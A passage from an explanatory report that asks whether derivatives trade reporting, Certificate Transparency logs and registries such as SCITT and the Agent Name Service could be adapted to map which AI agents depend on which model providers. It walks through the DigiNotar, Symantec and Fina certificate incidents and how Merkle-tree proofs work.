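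Agents probably also make far more calls than firms make trades, though nobody has counted the calls. EU repositories received about 53 million new or updated records a day in 2025. A million agents making 53 calls a day each would produce as many. The volume seems manageable, because a repository could collect a list of suppliers and call counts from each deployer instead of a record of every call. If 100,000 deployers had 20 suppliers each, the combined list would have 2 million lines, far fewer than the EU's list of derivatives.

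A unit of exposure is harder to find. Counting calls has the same weakness as ranking dealers by the size of their contracts. The closest equivalent to Abad and colleagues' calculation would be to estimate what share of each agent's work would fail in a standard event, such as a one-hour outage at P. Analysts can work out the effect of an interest rate rise on a swap from its terms alone, but they can't do this for an agent because the deployer would have to test its fallback and report the result. A regulator would have trouble checking that report.

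Netting doesn't apply to agents either. Two debts can cancel because both are sums of money, but if two agents rely on each other, a failure of either can stop both. A fallback is more like netting because it reduces exposure, but it can also fail when it is most needed. Bank B's balanced book depended on A being able to pay, just as an agent's fallback depends on the second provider staying up when the first goes down.

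The three codes are easier to adapt to agents. LEIs already identify many companies, a trace ID could pair the two records of a call, and an exact model version or a hash of the model file could serve as a product code. Pairing might be easier than it was for derivatives, because software can pass a trace ID along automatically. But derivatives firms were legally required to report and regulators could correct them, and about a tenth of their records still had no match more than a decade after reporting began, so a voluntary scheme for agents would probably leave a larger share unmatched.

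Next-day reports would also arrive too late to help during most outages, which often end within hours. They would be more useful before an outage, for finding out how many companies rely on the same provider.

The biggest difference is that no regulator is responsible for collecting such records for agents in general. Financial regulators already supervised most of the large banks when derivatives reporting began, so they could add a reporting duty and follow up on errors. Deployers of AI agents range from banks to hobbyists, and many have no supervisor. DTCC's registry is a more encouraging precedent, because it began before any of the reporting laws, and firms used it to settle payments on their swaps. Companies that handle billing for agents' calls could build similar records for their own purposes, although outsiders would have no more right to see them than they had to see DTCC's in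 2008.

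## Certificate Transparency and public append-only logs

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of web certificates that anyone can read. The companies that issue the certificates add nearly all of the records, because the major browsers would otherwise reject the certificates, and no regulator collects them. The system was created in response to a break-in in 2011.

### The DigiNotar break-in

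When a browser connects to an airline's site, the airline's server presents a certificate, which ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Each browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted authorities, any of which can issue a certificate for any site. An attacker who gets a certificate for the airline's site from one careless authority, and who can intercept a user's traffic, can pose as the airline.

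In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. One was for google.com, and the attackers used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran for weeks before a user there reported a browser warning. Google could hardly have found the certificate earlier, because there was no public list to search. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the break-in led to Certificate Transparency. The system gives a domain's real owner a way to find out about a false certificate, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one.

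### From submission to proof

A new certificate for the airline would go through these steps:

1. The authority checks that the airline controls its name and sends a near-final copy of the certificate to at least two logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry soon, usually within a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the certificate and gives it to the airline.
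4. Each operator adds the entry to its log and signs a new fingerprint of the whole log.
5. A browser that visits the airline's site checks the timestamps and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
6. Monitors, which are programs that read every new entry, alert the airline to any certificate in its name. If the airline didn't order it, the airline can ask the authority to revoke it.

The timestamps mean the airline doesn't have to wait for the log to update. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that the entry is in the log. If the operator can't supply it, that is evidence that the log isn't working correctly.

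The fingerprint in step 4 comes from a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. If anyone changes an entry, the root no longer matches.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, give a sample proof for the last of eight entries. If the entries run from 0 to 7, someone who holds entry 7 can hash it and combine the result with three hashes from the proof:

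| Hash from the proof | What the reader combines it with | Entries the result covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry 6 | The reader's own hash of entry 7 | 6 and 7 |
| Entries 4 and 5 | The result of the first row | 4 to 7 |
| Entries 0 to 3 | The result of the second row | 0 to 7 |

If the final result equals the signed root, this inclusion proof shows that entry 7 is in the log. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can handle, so a log with n entries needs log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. Each hash takes 32 bytes.

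| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends a hash covering the four new entries, and the reader combines it with the saved root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the result would not match the new root.

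An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, who would notice only if they compared root hashes. Recording each certificate in at least two logs makes this harder, since every log's operator would have to cheat.

Neither kind of proof can rule out other certificates in the airline's name. A monitor has to read every entry in the log to do that.

### Why the authorities take part

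The plan was that browsers would eventually refuse certificates that weren't in a log. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling expected this to force certificate authorities to log every certificate they issued. Chrome and Apple began requiring proof of logging in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2025.

A few companies make nearly all the browsers people use, so they could impose the rule without a law or an agreement among all the certificate authorities. An authority that ignored it would be selling certificates that browsers rejected, and its customers would notice the same day. European regulators, by contrast, have spent years pressing individual firms to improve their derivatives reports.

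The rule also cost browser makers little. A browser can check timestamps almost instantly, and most browser makers don't compete with the authorities. (Google does run an authority, so the separation isn't complete.)

As a by-product, the logs provide a nearly complete public record of websites' dependence on certificate authorities. Each entry shows which authority issued a site's certificate, so anyone can count the sites that use each authority. It is harder to judge how much an outage at an authority would affect those sites, because existing certificates normally keep working until they expire and a site can usually get a new one from another authority.

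### Certificates that someone noticed, and twelve that nobody did

Google first used the logs to catch a large authority in September 2015, when it found that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec reported that its staff had issued 23 unauthorised test certificates, for Google and a few other organisations. Google then searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. When Symantec looked again, it found another 164 covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. After further failures, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018.

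Cloudflare's own case went much less well. The company runs a public DNS service at 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without asking Cloudflare. Fina said it had been testing its systems and someone had entered the wrong address.

| Certificates | Time until Fina revoked them |
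| --- | --- |
| 5 | 33 minutes or less |
| 4 | 19 to 42 days |
| 3 | 9 to 102 days, all ending on 4 September 2025 |

Fina had therefore revoked nine of the certificates before anyone outside Fina reported the problem. Somebody there presumably knew the tests were going wrong, but Fina kept issuing certificates.

The entries were in public logs throughout. The first public report that Cloudflare mentions is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws, and its staff misrouted both. The right team learned of the problem from a public mailing list on 3 September. It declared an incident at 12:08 and had a list of nine certificates by 12:23.

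Cloudflare was better placed to notice than most companies, because it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates. But the monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also has so many certificates that staff could not review every alert, and its filters were too crude to pick out the suspicious ones. Because so many alerts were irrelevant, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

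Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept that victim's traffic. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but the lists used by Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

The discovery also involved some luck. The certificates would have worked just as well in most DNS software if Fina had never logged them, because that software doesn't check for timestamps.

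A log entry is useful only if someone who can recognise a problem reads it. For certificates, that is usually someone who works for the owner of the name and knows which certificates the company ordered. An outsider might find nothing odd about a certificate for 1.1.1.1. Three weeks after the incident, Cloudflare opened a public dashboard that makes the logs easier to search, but someone still has to search them.

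### Internal names in public view

Fina's certificates also show how the logs reduce privacy. They list names such as `testssl.finatest.hr` and `ssltest5`, which Fina appears to have used only for tests. Any company that gets an ordinary certificate for an internal machine permanently publishes that machine's name. A name such as `merger-with-b.example.com` could reveal a deal, and an attacker who saw `old-vpn.example.com` could try that machine first.

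Leaks like these could occasionally help someone mapping dependencies. A certificate for `p-gateway.travel.example` would suggest that the travel company's agents use model provider P.

Engineers proposed letting certificate authorities redact part of a name, so that the log would show only that a certificate existed for a machine under `example.com`. Browser makers did not adopt the idea, and the IETF left it out of the standard. Redaction would have made the logs much less useful to the people watching them, because a company with thousands of machines could not easily tell whether a redacted entry was for one of them or was a forgery. A dishonest authority could also hide the part of the name that would expose the forgery.

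A company can hide names by using a wildcard certificate instead. Cloudflare's certificate for its DNS service, for example, includes `*.cloudflare-dns.com`, which covers every name directly under that domain. But anyone who steals the key to a wildcard certificate can impersonate every machine whose name it covers.

### What a log costs to run

Cloudflare, Google and several certificate authorities operate logs at their own expense. Storing a log is less work than serving it and keeping it reliable. A log with a billion entries of 5 kilobytes each takes up 5 terabytes, which fits on one large disk, but if 100 monitors each read the whole log, the operator has to send out 500 terabytes. The log has to be reliable because certificate authorities need its timestamps to issue certificates that browsers will accept.

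Newer designs make logs easier to read. In 2024 Let's Encrypt introduced Sunlight, which stores the log as fixed files that anyone can easily copy, so the operator doesn't have to look up every request in a database. In 2025 Let's Encrypt announced that it would retire its older logs by early 2026. Cloudflare and Chrome have also begun experimenting with Merkle Tree Certificates, which use a Merkle tree to keep certificates small even with the larger signatures needed to resist quantum computers.

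A log of agents could probably use the same technology as certificate logs, and might be much smaller. It would still need operators willing to pay for it and readers with a reason to monitor it.

### Receipts for any signed statement

An IETF group has generalised Certificate Transparency under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Its architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. Henk Birkholz, one of its editors, also co-wrote the proposal for auditing chains of agents.

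In SCITT, a company signs a statement about a product, such as a list of its software components, and submits it to a log. The log's operator checks the signature, applies any other rules it has set, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. A customer can check the receipt without contacting the operator. The operator must also log its rules so that an auditor can repeat the checks later.

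A company can register a hash of a sensitive statement instead of the statement itself. The log may also be private, whereas certificate logs are open to everyone.

As with the proposed audit records, a registered statement can still be false, and a company can omit some statements. Birkholz and colleagues advise customers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a log they trust. Browsers apply the same rule to certificates, but SCITT doesn't provide anyone to enforce it.

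IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* shows the level of interest in using these logs for AI. In late November 2026, the page listed 39 related drafts besides the group's own documents, and 15 of them had "agent" in the title. One of those 15, on payments by agents, by then contained only a notice that its author was discontinuing it. Anyone can submit a draft, so the number is weak evidence that companies will adopt any of them.

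### GoDaddy's registry of agents

At least one registry of agents already has a log of this kind. According to kenhuangus's *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks*, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, launched an early public version by 20 November 2025. Visitors can look up an agent's certificates and a summary of its proof from the log.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that records agents in a log. To register an agent, a company submits a domain name, a version number, at least one address where others can reach the agent, and a request for an identity certificate. The registry checks that the company controls the domain, issues the certificate and adds an entry to its log. Whenever the company changes the agent's software, it has to register a new version, and the log links the new entry to the old one.

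The draft includes a sample entry for a customer-support agent. It contains less about dependencies than an agent card might:

| Information | In the sample entry? | What it adds to a map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain, agent name and version | Yes | A name that many companies' records could share |
| Legal Entity Identifier | Yes, though it is optional | The company behind the agent |
| Certificate fingerprints and dates | Yes | A way to confirm that a given agent is the registered one |
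| Functions the agent offers, such as looking up an order | No, only in the registration request and an optional card that the company publishes | What others might use the agent for |
| Underlying model | No | |
| Tools and services the agent calls | No | |

The optional card also links to a list of the agent's software components. That list might include the code that connects the agent to P but might omit P itself, which is a service rather than a component.

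Courtney and colleagues worry about a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. Their version rule would expose the change only if the supplier followed it, because the log records the version a company declares, not the code it runs. They leave checks on running software to future work. A deployer may not know about the change if its model provider made it.

Checking the log is also optional for customers, who can rely on an agent's ordinary web certificate, add a check against DNS records, or consult the log as well. If the log is unreachable, the customer relies on the first two checks and records the failure. An agent without a log entry could therefore still find plenty of business, whereas a site with an unlogged certificate loses most of its visitors.

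The same company may run both the registry and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who compromised that company could forge entries without any independent check. They suggest publishing the log's root on a public ledger that the company doesn't control, and later letting one company register an agent while another runs the log. Their draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026, and no newer version seems to have replaced it.

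### What a log of hashes can prove

Companies could log several kinds of information about agents, but most of it would be evidence of timing and authorship:

| Entry | What it proves | What it shows about dependencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent's registration | The company declared this version by a certain date | Nothing, unless the entry lists suppliers |
| A hash of a model file | The developer had released this exact file by a certain date | Nothing, until a deployer states which file its agent runs |
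| A hash of audit records | Nobody has changed the records since | Nothing, until the company opens the records |
| A signed list of suppliers | The company made this claim | Direct links, if the list is true and complete |

A single hash can cover a very large number of records. Courtney and colleagues aim for 1,000 registrations an hour, or about 8.8 million a year, which is enough for agents and their versions but not for every call they make. A deployer with a million calls a day could build its own Merkle tree from the day's records and publicly log only the root hash. To prove later that the tree included a particular record, it would need 20 hashes from its own tree and up to 30 from a public log with a billion entries, or up to 1,600 bytes in total.

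Suppose that in the earlier example of ten agents, every deployer, the search company and P all did this. Someone reading the log the day before P failed would see when each company had registered something, and nothing about who had called whom. From the log alone, the number of agents known to depend on P would be zero. (Birkholz and colleagues warn that even such a log can reveal the order in which a company built and released its products.)

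After the failure, a regulator could ask the companies to open their records and would find all eight agents. The regulator could then use the log to confirm that the search company had not rewritten its records to hide its use of P. But if the company had never recorded its calls to P, its incomplete records would still match their hashes.

### Who could do the browser's job

A browser can enforce logging because a certificate is useful only when a site presents it, and the browser can check at that point whether it was logged. A call from the search tool to P works whether or not it is logged, and there is no browser between them to check.

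Websites could refuse agents that have no logged registration, using signed requests to identify each agent. This would make the list of agents more complete but would not reveal their suppliers. It would also give a site like Amazon another reason to turn away rivals' agents.

The platforms where businesses build agents have more influence over tools. A platform could refuse to connect its customers' agents to any tool whose operator hadn't logged a list of suppliers. The search company would then have to publish a list. The platform could check that the list was in the log, but not that it was complete, so the search company could still leave P out.

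Only P could reliably enforce the rule on its customers, because it receives their calls. It could refuse any customer that had not logged that it uses P. If the search company had to log that it uses P, and the two agents' deployers logged that they use the search tool, anyone could count the eight agents. A few companies might be able to enforce the rule widely, since nearly all of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index relied on three families of models. The rule would not cover agents whose operators run their own models.

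P seems to have little reason to do this, because the log would publish its customer list, and customers who objected could move to a provider that didn't ask. Registering only hashes would hide the names from competitors, but it would also keep outsiders from seeing who depends on P, much as redacting names would have made certificates harder to monitor. P could at least spot anyone who falsely claimed to be a customer. Probably only P and the search company would notice if a true entry were missing.

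A large customer could use a log in a more limited way. Banks in the EU already have to ask for the names of some subcontractors, and a bank could require each supplier's list to come with a receipt from the log. If the search company later claimed to have told the bank about P before the failure, the bank could check the date on the receipt. The log would need only a hash of the list, because the bank would already have the text.
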